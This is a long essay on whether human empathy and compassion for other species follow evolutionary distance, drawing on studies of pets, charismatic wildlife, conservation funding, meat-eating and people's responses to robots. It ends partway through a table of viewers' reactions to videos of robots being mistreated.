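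Pets appeal to people partly because they look like babies. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large, round head, a high forehead, big eyes and a small nose and mouth trigger caregiving. *Pet Face*, a review of people's relationships with animals, describes this "baby schema" as a way of improving infants' chances of survival. The schema also works across species. In the experiment on faces, young children found the versions with more infantile proportions cuter, whatever the species. Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, had 24 people look at cute or less cute puppies before rating human babies. The puppies shifted the ratings, as pictures of babies did in another group, which suggests that people judge both with the same mechanism. Youthful proportions make even cartoon drawings of objects look cuter, according to *That brachycephalic look*,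 which is about short-muzzled dogs.

The young of many wild mammals also have these features, so the baby schema alone doesn't explain why pets are exceptions. But domestic animals often keep some juvenile features as adults. Ragusa lists this among the traits that selective breeding favoured, along with attention to human gaze and sensitivity to pointing. Breeding can change an animal's appeal without changing its divergence time from humans. Dogs and wolves are equally distant from us, so comparing them is a good way to look for the effects of domestication.

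In the best-known comparison, *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019) reported that dogs have a muscle for strongly raising the inner eyebrow and that wolves do not. This movement, which produces "puppy-dog eyes", makes a dog look more infantile and resembles a sad human expression. The researchers concluded that domestication had shaped the muscle, presumably because people took better care of dogs that made this face.

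Later dissections make that history unlikely. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-developed version of the muscle in coyotes. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports it in all 12 carcasses examined from four South American species, whose line split from that of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that an early ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it. The movement also may not be a signal to people. In an experiment both papers cite, it accompanied an eye movement 94% of the time, and dogs made it more often when no human was present.

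People can still find a dog's raised inner eyebrows appealing, whatever the expression's origin. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which shelter dogs that made this expression found homes sooner. Domestication may also have changed how dogs' facial muscles work. They have more fast-twitch fibres than wolves' facial muscles do, which suits them to quick expressions.

Domestication may also explain why mutual gaze raises oxytocin in dogs and their owners. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) write in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner* that gaze has this effect in European breeds but not in wolves. They found that giving dogs oxytocin made even Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves, gaze more at their owners.

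Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, point out that it was unclear whether oxytocin rises between any friendly dog and person or only between a dog and its owner. A rise with any dog could help make dogs as a species an exception to the decline in empathy with evolutionary distance, while a rise only with the owner would explain attachment to one animal.

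Attachment to one animal often doesn't extend to its species. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* notes that people in many Western countries love cats and dogs more than any other pets, yet abandon, neglect or needlessly put down huge numbers of them every year. In China and Vietnam, some people keep dogs and cats as pets and others eat them. Owners may also value a pet as a status symbol, a substitute child or an extension of themselves, none of which gives them a reason to care about a stranger's dog. A test that uses photographs of unfamiliar dogs would therefore miss much of what people feel for their own.

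Ragusa argues that living with pets strengthens empathy for mammals in general. The evidence for this is weak, and having a pet made no detectable difference to the French children's choices.

### Charismatic wild species

A charismatic species is a wild species with wide popular appeal. Conservationists have used the term since about 1990, mostly for animals that can raise money, but have seldom defined it. Albert, Luque and Courchamp (2018), in *The twenty most charismatic species*, therefore let people name the animals themselves. In an online survey, 4,522 respondents each listed the ten wild species they considered most charismatic, and so did 224 schoolchildren in England, France and Spain. The researchers also recorded which wild animals appeared on the websites of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities and on posters for Disney and Pixar films. They gave the four lists equal weight.

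The tiger came first, followed by the lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard and panda. Eighteen of the top twenty were mammals, the group that includes humans, and the other two were the great white shark, in 14th place, and the crocodile. The ranking of the mammals didn't follow their evolutionary distance from humans. The gorilla came tenth and the chimpanzee eleventh, and the list also included the koala, a marsupial that is more distantly related to humans than rats are.

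The online respondents could describe each animal as beautiful, cute, impressive, dangerous, rare or endangered. They chose "beautiful", "impressive" and "endangered" most often, but no single combination of these traits fitted all twenty species. They described the koala as cute but not impressive and the crocodile as dangerous but not beautiful, and nobody called the great white shark cute. Albert and colleagues conclude that an animal can be charismatic because it is endearing or terrifying, so resemblance to a baby is only one source of appeal.

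*Human preferences for species conservation* (Colléony, Clayton and colleagues, 2016) used a different measure: the choices of 10,066 donors to conservation, who could each "adopt" one of 29 animals at the Paris Zoological Park. The researchers measured a species' charisma by how often people in France searched for it on Google in 2014, and its distance from humans by rank, from 1 for primates to 9 for the tarantula. Some of the results are below.

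| Animal | Name | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | Aramis | 1,479 |
| West African giraffe | Adeline | 1,463 |
| Hyacinth macaw | Indigo | 367 |
| Greater bamboo lemur | Azufel | 345 |
| False tomato frog | Tana | 185 |
| Guinea baboon | Uyuni | 138 |
| Curly-haired tarantula | Tegu | 94 |
| Madagascar tree boa | Mandi | 91 |
| Griffon vulture | Satory | 60 |
| Arapaima, a large fish | Zyko | 26 |

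More charismatic species attracted more donors. Evolutionary distance had no detectable effect, though the estimate was in the expected direction and 29 animals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The lemur was the most popular primate but ranked tenth, and at least one bird ranked higher.

The website listed the animals alphabetically by name, and the evidence that this order influenced donors was almost as strong as the evidence that charisma did. The order probably contributed to Aramis and Adeline's success and to Zyko's failure. But Azufel, a primate, was third on the page, so the order can't explain why he did so poorly.

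Both measures of charisma have weaknesses. Some people who search for "jaguar" are looking for the car. Zoo websites and film posters show what professionals think will attract the public, and may help create the appeal that Albert and colleagues used them to measure. Most online respondents answered in French, and about 70% were women. Both studies also count favourites rather than measure average liking, so neither method can detect hatred. A tarantula can receive 94 adoptions from enthusiasts even if everyone else finds it repulsive.

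Size is the most consistent predictor of charisma. Nineteen of Albert and colleagues' twenty species are large. A review of nine studies, covering more than 13,000 vertebrates, found body size to be a good proxy for charisma; it is cited in *WASP*, a paper describing an archive of data on how people see species. Large animals also get more attention from film-makers and zoos, so size and fame are hard to separate. Researchers can get around this by inventing animals, which have no fame and no divergence time. *Coloring and size influence preferences for imaginary animals* (Curtin and Papworth, 2020) found that both coloring and size affected people's preferences and could predict donations to real species. The evidence on looks is mixed, however. Another online survey, in the United States, found that aesthetic traits mattered for real animals but not for imaginary ones.

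Looks alone don't make an animal famous. *Conservation prioritization can resolve the flagship species conundrum* draws on a list of 183 "Cinderella" mammals that have the large bodies and forward-facing eyes typical of conservation mascots, but that no known campaign uses. Exposure can help make an animal popular. The killer whale, despite its name, became a favourite after the film *Free Willy* (1993). Albert and colleagues suspect that campaigns created part of the panda's and the polar bear's charisma, but they can't say how much, because campaigners also choose animals that people already like.

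### The oak, the white shark and the tick

The 2019 survey's most striking exceptions concern compassion. Raters were much more willing to save the oak than other plants, and much less willing to save the tick than other invertebrates in its clade, although they felt they understood both species about as well as expected for their groups.

Miralles and colleagues suggest that the oak may benefit from its size, slow growth, long life and symbolic importance, or from an upright shape that vaguely resembles a human figure. The shape is the least convincing explanation, because it should also have raised the oak's empathy score. Beauty alone doesn't explain the oak's result either, since the rosebush in the survey did not stand out. Raters more likely thought that killing a tree that had taken a century or more to grow would be a greater loss.

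The great white shark's compassion score was higher than its empathy score or its evolutionary distance from humans would predict. The survey also included a catshark, which is equally distant from humans but much smaller, and Miralles and colleagues don't mention it as an exception. This suggests that the great white scored higher because of its size or because it is probably the most famous fish in the world, but the comparison can't separate the two. Some raters may also have known that it is threatened and thought it deserved to survive.

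Size doesn't explain every case. Faunalytics' *Love Thy Phylogenetic Neighbor?*, a summary of the survey, lists the beluga whale and the earthworm among the species that received more compassion than expected. The beluga's score is consistent with its size, but the earthworm's may come from its reputation for improving soil.

The tick had the lowest compassion score, 0.08, which Faunalytics wrongly describes as low empathy. If raters had felt nothing for any of the most distant species, each would still have scored about 0.19, so indifference can't explain the tick's score. Raters must have chosen even organisms such as jellyfish, mushrooms and seaweed over the tick in most pairings.

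Miralles and colleagues tentatively call this antipathy. This is plausible, but a forced choice doesn't measure how strong the feeling was. Some raters may also have reasoned that a tick they spared would bite someone. Either way, people's attitude to ticks has little to do with how well they feel they understand them.

### Disease, danger and disgust

Ragusa argues that people evolved to avoid venomous animals, such as some snakes and spiders, and carriers of disease, such as mosquitoes and rodents. An inherited wariness could thus lower concern for animals that are harmless today. People also dislike bats, rats and hyenas for being active at night, for scavenging, or because stories portray them as sinister or dirty.

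Danger alone doesn't make people hate a species. Tigers, lions, hippopotamuses and crocodiles all kill people, yet they are among the twenty most charismatic animals. Albert and colleagues suggest that dangerousness attracts many respondents. People may hate animals that disgust them more than animals that frighten them. A tiger is large and easy to see, and most Europeans will only ever meet one behind a fence, so they can enjoy being frightened of it. Ticks and rats are small, hide well, and bring disease into people's homes or onto their skin.

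This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by showing people the same unfamiliar animal and describing it as venomous, disease-carrying or harmless. If disgust matters more than fear, people should feel the least compassion for the animal when it is described as carrying disease.

The evidence that people feel especially little empathy for spiders and snakes is weaker than these animals' reputation suggests. The 2019 survey included a spider, but only the tick scored well below the other low-scoring species. In Paris, the tarantula and the tree boa each attracted more donors than the griffon vulture or a chameleon, although the people who chose them were presumably not those who fear them. Ragusa reports that people raised with reptiles often have a flatter gradient. This may mean that experience can weaken the aversion, or that children who already like reptiles are more likely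 to ask to keep them.

Rats are the clearest case of aversion outweighing evolutionary closeness. The Dutch pest controllers' clients cared far less about the welfare of pest rats and mice than that of laboratory animals, many of which are the same species. Ancestry and appearance therefore can't explain much of the difference. The respondents seem to have objected to what rodents do in a barn, such as spoiling food and spreading disease.

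This also counts against Ragusa's view that intelligence, sociability and readable signals are the strongest predictors of an animal's moral standing. Rats and spotted hyenas learn quickly and live in groups, yet Ragusa lists both among the mammals people dislike. Those traits may well help the octopus, but they don't protect an animal people regard as a pest.

### Whether the exceptions refute the gradient

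The gradient is a claim about averages, so a few exceptions can't refute it. They would be a problem if they were so large or so common that divergence time predicted little. The statistics that Miralles and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how much it predicts. They tested the linear and squared terms of each curve with F statistics, which compare the variation a term explains with the variation left over. With 52 species and three fitted numbers, 49 degrees of freedom remain. If the researchers added the linear term first, the share of variation that divergence time explains is:

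R² = (F₁ + F₂) / (F₁ + F₂ + 49)

For empathy, the two F values are 258 and 99.8, which gives an R² of 0.88. For compassion, they are 76.6 and 39.0, which gives an R² of 0.70. Divergence time therefore leaves about 12% of the variation in empathy scores and about 30% in compassion scores unexplained. If the researchers tested the terms in another common way, the R² values could be lower, but not below 0.84 for empathy and 0.61 for compassion.

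These figures probably overstate the link between empathy and evolutionary distance, because the researchers deliberately left out domestic animals and tried to avoid media favourites. A survey with more dogs, cats, pandas, rats and bats would almost certainly find a weaker link. The figures describe how people respond to a wide range of mostly unfamiliar wild species, and would be a poor guide to how people treat the animals they live with.

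Ragusa says that the exceptions are not random noise, which is true of the largest ones. Chance could not have produced the tick's score, and many exceptions have a recognisable cause, such as infant-like features, size, fame or disease. But it is easy to find a cause after seeing the scores. If the earthworm had scored badly, its sliminess would have explained that just as well. A fair test would be to predict how new species will deviate before measuring their scores. If the explanations given here are right, a giant sequoia and a whale shark should get more compassion than expected from their evolutionary distance, and a leech and a mosquito should get less.

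The exceptions best fit the view that evolutionary distance is a proxy for other traits. People value a laboratory rat and a barn rat differently, although both are equally distant from humans, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Distance predicts empathy well because it closely tracks how human an organism looks and behaves, and few other things seem to affect whether people feel they understand it. Compassion also depends on whether people find an animal appealing, think its death would be a loss or expect it to harm them, and these judgements are much less closely related to ancestry.

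## Whether empathy predicts whom people help

In the 2019 survey, raters could spare the oak or condemn the tick with one click. Outside a survey, helping an animal usually means giving something up, such as money, a meal or the chance to help somebody else. A person can feel sorry for a pig and still eat it, so compassion for a species doesn't guarantee that people treat it well. Research on choices between lives, conservation spending and food shows how closely people's behavior follows the empathy gradient.

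### Choices between lives

Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017), in *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, gave 256 undergraduates a made-up news report of a brutal beating. Each student read one version, in which the victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, the students then rated how strongly they felt 16 emotions. Six of these, including sympathy, tenderness and compassion, made up the empathy score, so it measures compassion more than shared feeling. Scores were highest for the infant and lowest for the adult human. Levin's explanation, quoted in the ABA Journal, is that people think adults can protect themselves but see grown dogs as large puppies.

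People don't always choose to save the victim they feel more compassion for. Levin and colleagues found that students felt more compassion for a dog than for a grown man, but Wilks and Caviola found that most adults would save one person even over a hundred dogs. The results may differ because Levin and colleagues asked about feelings, while Wilks and Caviola asked for a decision. It may also matter that Levin's students read about a single victim, whereas Wilks and Caviola's participants had to compare two.

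Penn State's *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?* describes 2022 experiments by Daryl Cameron and colleagues on how comparing humans with animals affects people's willingness to empathize. In the first, 193 people chose repeatedly between a human and a koala, then saw a photograph of the one they had chosen and tried to share its experience. They chose the human more often and said that empathizing with an animal was harder. In two further experiments, with 192 and 197 people, the human and the koala appeared in separate tasks, and participants could either empathize or just describe what they saw. They chose empathy more often for the koala than for the human, and tended to avoid it only for the human.

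Removing the comparison therefore reversed the preference. Cameron suggests that people may side with humans in disputes over land if they think the land must go either to people or to wildlife. But in some of these disputes, the interests of people and wildlife conflict however the choice is presented.

Koalas are also unusually popular. In *The effects of stereotypes about animals' competence and warmth on empathy choice*, Swim, Guerriero and colleagues repeated the separate task with 16 species, testing 173 students and then another 202. The students chose empathy less than half the time for every group of animals. They chose it more often for animals that people consider competent, such as elephants and tigers, than for cows, chickens or snakes. How friendly people consider the animal mattered less.

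Comparing humans with animals doesn't explain why people favour humans when they have to choose whom to help. They might favour humans for their more advanced minds or simply for being human. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *Humans first* by describing chimpanzees, monkeys and aliens with different levels of mental ability. American participants said which of two individuals a person should help if they could help only one.

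| Choice | Favoured the human | No preference | Favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired human or equally able chimpanzee, both with some language | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| More severely impaired human or abler chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human or abler chimpanzee, including chimpanzees with human-level or greater intelligence | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human or monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
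| Human or alien from a species with basic minds | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Human or alien from a species with advanced minds | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |

Ability made some difference, but most participants favoured the human even over a more capable chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership is the main reason for this preference. Many participants thought that members of any species should put their own species first, so their preference for humans was partly loyalty. Others seemed to regard humans as more valuable no matter which species was doing the rescuing.

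The results for aliens are hard to explain with any theory based on ancestry. An alien would presumably share no ancestor with humans, so it would be more distant than any organism on Earth. Yet participants favoured humans less strongly over aliens than over monkeys, even when members of the alien species typically had only basic minds. Participants may have imagined the aliens as looking human, in which case resemblance could still explain the result.

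*Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found, in experiments with 3,288 people, that participants favoured humans over animals less when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. Thinking emotionally also made them favour dogs more strongly over other animals. The preference for human lives therefore probably rests more on a moral principle than on empathy, and it creates a sharp division between humans and all other animals that the photograph scores barely show.

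### Money for conservation

Conservation budgets show what institutions and donors will pay to protect. In 2025, Benoit Guénard and a team at the University of Hong Kong published an analysis of 14,566 projects from 1992 to 2016, worth $1.963 billion. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports that vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%.

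This division looks like the empathy gradient, and Ragusa argues that animals closer to humans, especially mammals, attract a disproportionate share of conservation attention. Even the equal shares for plants and invertebrates fit, since empathy scores are low for both. But relatedness predicts attention and funding poorly among vertebrates, where the photograph tests distinguish best between species. According to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, primates, big cats and elephants receive most of the attention and funding, while rodents and bats receive little, even though rodents are more closely related to humans than cats or elephants are. Turtles and tortoises received 91% of the money for reptiles, although snakes, lizards and crocodiles are just as distantly related to humans.

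Extinction risk does not explain how funding was distributed well either. Amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species but received less than 3% of the funding. More than 500 projects focused on charismatic species such as the grey wolf and the brown bear, neither of which is globally threatened.

Charisma explains more about which species people help. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Most conservation funds go to large vertebrates at expense of neglected species*, projects devoted to a single species accounted for 53% of all funding, and 47 species received nearly 40% of that money. Those 47 species therefore received about a fifth of the total, or almost $9 million each on average. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites a study by Bellon of US federal spending on threatened species, in which a species' popularity online affected its funding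 more than its official priority rank did. The donors at the Paris zoo also responded to charisma and showed no detectable preference for species closely related to humans.

Some of the imbalance may have little to do with preference. Plant Based News' *Conservation Funding Prioritizes Large Mammals Over More Threatened Species, Study Finds* reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature has assessed the status of 80% of vertebrates but only 1.8% of invertebrates. Funders are unlikely to choose a threatened beetle if nobody knows it is threatened, though people's lack of interest in beetles may be one reason nobody has checked. Elephants need far more land than snails, so protecting them would cost more even if people cared equally about both. A reserve for elephants also protects the beetles that live there, but the money counts as spending on elephants.

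Guénard's team found no consistent link between a species' funding and the recovery of its population. This may partly be because funders choose some species that are already in steep decline.

We can't tell from budgets whether the people who empathize with a species are the ones who pay for it. In their second experiment, Swim and colleagues asked students how much they would give, from $0 to $30, to the welfare of each species. Students offered more to the species they had more often chosen to empathize with, but how often they chose to empathize explained only about 1% of the variation in their offers. Three choices per species are a crude measure of empathy, so the true link may be stronger.

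The type of animal made a much larger difference. Students offered an average of $17.67 for bears, leopards, tigers and lions, and $11.41 for cows, ducks, hamsters and rabbits. Relatedness can't explain this gap, because hamsters and rabbits are closer to humans than the four predators are, and cows are equally close. Ducks are more distant, but even if students had offered nothing for them, the other three species would have averaged only $15.21. The students may reasonably have thought that tigers need the money more than hamsters do, and none of them had to pay.

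### Animals people eat

Europeans eat a great many pigs and hardly any beetles, even though they empathize more with pigs than with fish, and more with fish than with beetles. Pigs and cows are also as closely related to humans as dogs and tigers are. Custom and taste clearly affect what people eat more than evolutionary distance does, and people may avoid beetles out of disgust rather than concern.

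Most people dislike harming animals, yet most eat meat, which psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to ease the discomfort is to believe that the animals people eat don't have much of a mind. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies that tested this idea. In the first, people attributed less mind to animals they considered suitable to eat. This could simply mean that people prefer to eat animals they already think have simple minds. In the second, however, meat-eaters denied more of the animals' mental abilities after being reminded that meat involves animal suffering. In the third, people who expected to eat meat shortly also denied more of these abilities.

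Eating meat can also affect moral judgement. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) asked participants to eat dried beef or dried nuts and then judge a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow lower moral status and felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef affected beliefs about the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly.

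*Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies by Bastian and colleagues and again supported motivated denial, though the effect was weaker than in the original studies.

These experiments make it harder to explain conduct by empathy, because how people treat animals also changes what they believe about them. If people attribute less of a mind to pigs because they eat them, a correlation between low attributed sentience and bad treatment is partly caused by the treatment. This does not explain all meat-eating, though. In Bogotá and Curitiba, people rated cattle about as capable of feeling as a human baby, and presumably many of them eat beef. Like the Dutch pest controllers' clients, people can believe that an animal suffers and still give its suffering little weight.

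### Sharing feelings and attributing them

People who empathize more with animals might still treat them better, whichever species they prefer. In *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures affective and cognitive empathy toward animals separately, with 11 statements for each. Someone high in affective empathy might report a twinge in their own foot when a person steps on a cat's paw. The cognitive statements are about what animals feel, such as that rats in glue traps feel terror. On a scale from 1 to 7, average scores were about 4 for affective empathy and 6 for cognitive empathy, so people attribute feelings to animals much more readily than they share them.

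In the first of two studies, 150 people, mostly British students, also reported how often they ate various foods. A negative correlation in the table means that people with more empathy tended to eat that food less often.

| Food | Correlation with affective empathy | Correlation with cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Beef | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Chicken | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Fish | −0.07 | −0.06 |
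| Shellfish | −0.03 | −0.10 |

For affective empathy, the correlations weaken as evolutionary distance grows, as one would expect if empathy mainly kept people from eating animals closely related to humans. But with 150 people, many of the differences between foods could be due to chance. Some participants had also given up meat but not fish, and may have eaten more fish as a result. Even for pork, affective empathy accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how often people eat it.

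In Piazza and colleagues' second study, of 301 adults in Britain, people who restricted their meat consumption scored higher on both affective and cognitive empathy. The difference was, if anything, larger for cognitive empathy (0.71 standard deviations, against 0.55 for affective). This study therefore gives less support to their conclusion that affective empathy is particularly associated with avoiding meat.

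Cognitive empathy was more closely related to moral concern than affective empathy was. Participants sorted 32 animals into those they felt obliged to show concern for and those they did not. The number of animals in the first group correlated at 0.47 with cognitive empathy and 0.26 with affective empathy. Once the researchers accounted for cognitive empathy and a sense of solidarity with animals, affective empathy made no detectable difference.

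The cognitive statements, however, measure how sentient people believe animals are. People who think more kinds of animal suffer would be expected to feel obligations to more kinds. The experiments on meat suggest that the influence may also run the other way, since people who have given up pork have less reason to deny that pigs suffer.

The questionnaire therefore can't show which kind of empathy leads people to help. Both studies relied on self-report, and neither measured actual help. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found a stronger link to behavior in *The moral standing of animals*. They measured people's speciesism, which predicted donations, time given to help animals and food choices better than existing related measures could alone. People's beliefs about what they owe animals may thus matter at least as much as their empathy.

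### How much of conduct the gradient explains

No study has compared how relatedness, the sacrifice required, self-interest and custom affect the way people treat the same species, so nobody knows how much of that treatment the gradient explains. Divergence time explained about 70% of the variation in the 2019 compassion scores, but those choices required no sacrifice. The share is probably much lower for actual treatment.

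The gradient is most useful for explaining broad differences, such as why vertebrates attract more money than insects. It poorly predicts how people treat particular mammals. Pigs, dogs and tigers are equally related to us, but people eat pigs, keep dogs as companions and use tigers as conservation mascots. Self-interest can also lead people to treat members of the same species differently, as with rats in laboratories and rats in barns.

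Institutions can choose not to follow the decline in empathy with evolutionary distance. Piazza and colleagues note that the United Kingdom has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters in law because of evidence that they can suffer, although they are far more distantly related to humans than fish are.

A direct test would give people real money and let them pay to spare different animals from the same harm, with prices that vary between choices. If people choose to spare a fox over a trout when each costs a dollar, but choose the cheaper trout when the fox costs fifty, empathy affects what they do only when acting on it costs little.

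## Where robots fall on the scale of human empathy

Humans share a common ancestor with every animal and plant in the studies so far, even oaks, so each has a divergence time from humans. Robots have no common ancestor with humans and no divergence time, because engineers build them. Many people still feel sorry for a robot dog when someone kicks it, so it is reasonable to ask how people's responses to robots compare with their responses to animals.

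### Why the animal curve can't be extended to robots

One could try treating a robot as the most distant relative of all and following the 2019 empathy curve past the plants. The result depends on which curve one follows. Suppose that the empathy score E starts at 0.9, roughly what raters gave humans and other great apes, and that T is the divergence time in millions of years. With the coefficients that Miralles and colleagues published, a straight line and a quadratic curve are:

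E = 0.9 − 0.0012T

E = 0.9 − 0.0012T + 0.00000053T²

They also fitted a broken line, which falls until 611 million years and then stays flat.

| Divergence time (millions of years) | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Broken line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.43 | still falling |
| 750 | 0.00 | 0.30 | flat |
| 1,130 | −0.46 | 0.22 | flat |
| 1,496 (plants) | −0.90 | 0.29 | flat |
| 2,264 | −1.82 | 0.90 | flat |

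The straight line reaches zero at 750 million years and then goes negative, which is impossible for a share of pairings. The quadratic curve is lowest at about 1,130 million years, then rises back to 0.9 by 2,264 million years, which would mean that people understand an organism that distant as well as they understand an orangutan. If a robot's divergence time were infinite, its score would be minus infinity on the straight line, plus infinity on the quadratic curve and a low constant on the broken line.

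The broken line gives the only believable answer, but it isn't evidence about robots, because the sample contains nothing more distant than plants and the flat stretch may come partly from forcing raters to choose between organisms they felt nothing for. The straight line is also too steep, because its slope comes from the fit that includes the squared term. A line fitted on its own would reach zero later, though it would still go negative eventually. Starting at 0.8 would move the straight line's zero to 667 million years but wouldn't move the quadratic curve's lowest point.

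All this assumes that T counts from zero. Researchers often centre a variable by subtracting its average before they fit a curve, which would change what the 0.0012 means. Miralles and colleagues report centring raters' ages and the number of kinds of pet each rater owned, but not divergence times. The range of possible scores also rules out centring divergence times. Four of the 52 species are plants and about 16 others have divergence times of at least 615 million years, so the average is at least 300 million. Subtracting 300 million would make the curve fall by 1.08 between humans and plants, which is more than the whole range of possible scores. Without centring, it falls by 0.61.

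A better curve wouldn't help, because robots and humans have no common ancestor and therefore no divergence time, T. Setting T to infinity would be arbitrary, since someone could equally argue for zero because humans made the robot. People also don't seem to treat the lack of a common ancestor as extreme distance. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants favoured humans less strongly over aliens than over monkeys. The same lack of a common ancestor prevents the curve from predicting how robots might respond to humans.

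### What resemblance predicts

The anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis is easier to apply to robots, because it says that people respond to visible human features, and a robot can have those without inheriting them. A humanoid robot has matching left and right sides, a head, four limbs, hands and an upright posture. A robot dog usually has the first three or something like them. A robot vacuum cleaner has no head or limbs, which makes it about as hard to recognise as an animal as a scallop is. If k is the number of human features and g is a function that rises with k, then:

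E = g(k)

The humanoid should therefore get the most empathy, followed by the robot dog and then the vacuum cleaner. The equation also predicts that people will empathize about equally with a real dog and a robot dog that looks like one, because both have the same k, and that a convincing humanoid will get more empathy than a chimpanzee.

Few people would expect that, since they know that a robot is a machine. One can allow for this knowledge by subtracting a penalty m from the score of every robot:

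E = g(k) − m

Robots would then keep the same order among themselves, but each would rank below the animals it resembles. The size of m measures how much people's responses depend on what they know rather than what they see.

The order might not hold either. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people find a robot more appealing the more human it looks, until it looks almost human and repels them. In that case, g would rise, dip and rise again.

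### Rating robots and animals together

Mattiassi and colleagues (2021) showed participants mistreated humans, animals, robots and objects in the same study, which allows responses to robots and animals to be compared. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* cites their work for the argument that a robot needn't have social abilities for people to empathize with its apparent pain.

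The most detailed comparison is *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), in which 975 people in the United States rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a chimpanzee, a cat, an ant, a river and a rock. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description for each of 13 entities. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each entity could feel pain and pleasure, how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. The average of the last two ratings is the entity's "moral patiency", meaning its capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

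Among the AI systems, Jennie, a robotic puppy, had the highest moral patiency, at 35.9. Sophia, a humanoid that gives public speeches, came second, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner came last, at 18.4. The Roomba's position fits the resemblance account, but under that account Sophia should have come first. Participants also thought Jennie slightly more capable of feeling than Sophia.

Jennie may have done well because it looks like a baby animal and a pet, both of which raise people's concern for real animals. The descriptions may also have mattered. Jennie's mentioned companionship, emotional support and facial expressions, while the description of Spot, another four-legged robot, was about industrial inspections. Spot's moral patiency rating was no higher than a self-driving Tesla's. A car has hardly any human features, so resemblance can't explain why it matched Spot. Ladak and colleagues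 suggest that having a physical body may matter, since the four highest-rated systems all had one.

Being a machine greatly lowers the moral patiency people attribute to a robot. Participants rated every AI system below an ant on this measure, including Jennie, a robotic puppy. They put Jennie's capacity to feel at 16.9 out of 100, far below that of any animal in the study. If people judged by looks alone, a lifelike puppy should have scored well above an ant, which has six legs, no fur and no readable face.

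The exact size of the penalty is harder to determine. Ladak and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts moral patiency from how well people think an entity can plan, act and feel. Among entities thought to have none of these abilities, it puts an AI 17.7 points below a non-AI. But the equation overestimates the score for a rock, predicting about 35 points when participants gave it 11.7. The non-AI entities are a poor baseline because they include a river, which people want to protect for reasons unrelated to whether it has a mind. The equation also compares entities that people think have similar minds, whereas m compares entities that look alike.

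These ratings measure attributed sentience and moral concern. They don't measure whether people feel they understand a robot puppy better than an ant, as the 2019 empathy question would. Many people might well choose the puppy, because its expressions are designed to be readable. Repeating the photograph test with robots included would settle this. It would also measure m directly if half the raters saw unlabeled photographs, as in 2019, and the other half were told which ones showed robots.

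In other surveys, people also place AI far from the centre of their concern, but there is less evidence from these surveys on how it compares with particular animals. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people placed AI and robots further from the centre of their moral circle than apple trees and murderers. In a survey by Anthis and colleagues, people felt more concern for human-like robots than for animal-like ones, as expected if empathy depends on resemblance to humans. That survey described general types of robot, whereas Jennie and Sophia are particular products with different purposes.

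People didn't treat AIs like animals in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI, even though the question assumed that the AIs were sentient. Average support for including sentient AIs, animals and the environment in the moral circle differed between all three. Doubt that AI can feel might therefore not be the only reason people give it little concern.

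In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of 1,000 American adults agreed at least somewhat that non-human entities have feelings. The question gave animals, nature and robots as examples, so people could agree while thinking only of dogs, and the result doesn't show how many believe robots have feelings.

### Videos of people mistreating robots

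Films of robots being mistreated should produce stronger reactions than descriptions and still pictures, which may give people little reason to feel anything. *Feeling with a robot* describes an early experiment in which participants watched 30-second clips of people shouting at or pushing robots, which ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android called Alice. They then said how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. Participants showed more empathy for the human-looking robots than for the mechanical ones.

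In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison by showing 201 people one of three videos each. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged, spider-like robot. In the other two, people kicked or pushed a robot, either a two-legged one or a humanoid, until it fell over. Software detected angry facial expressions through the viewers' webcams, and the viewers then rated the robot and their own emotions.

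| Average response | Spider-like | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
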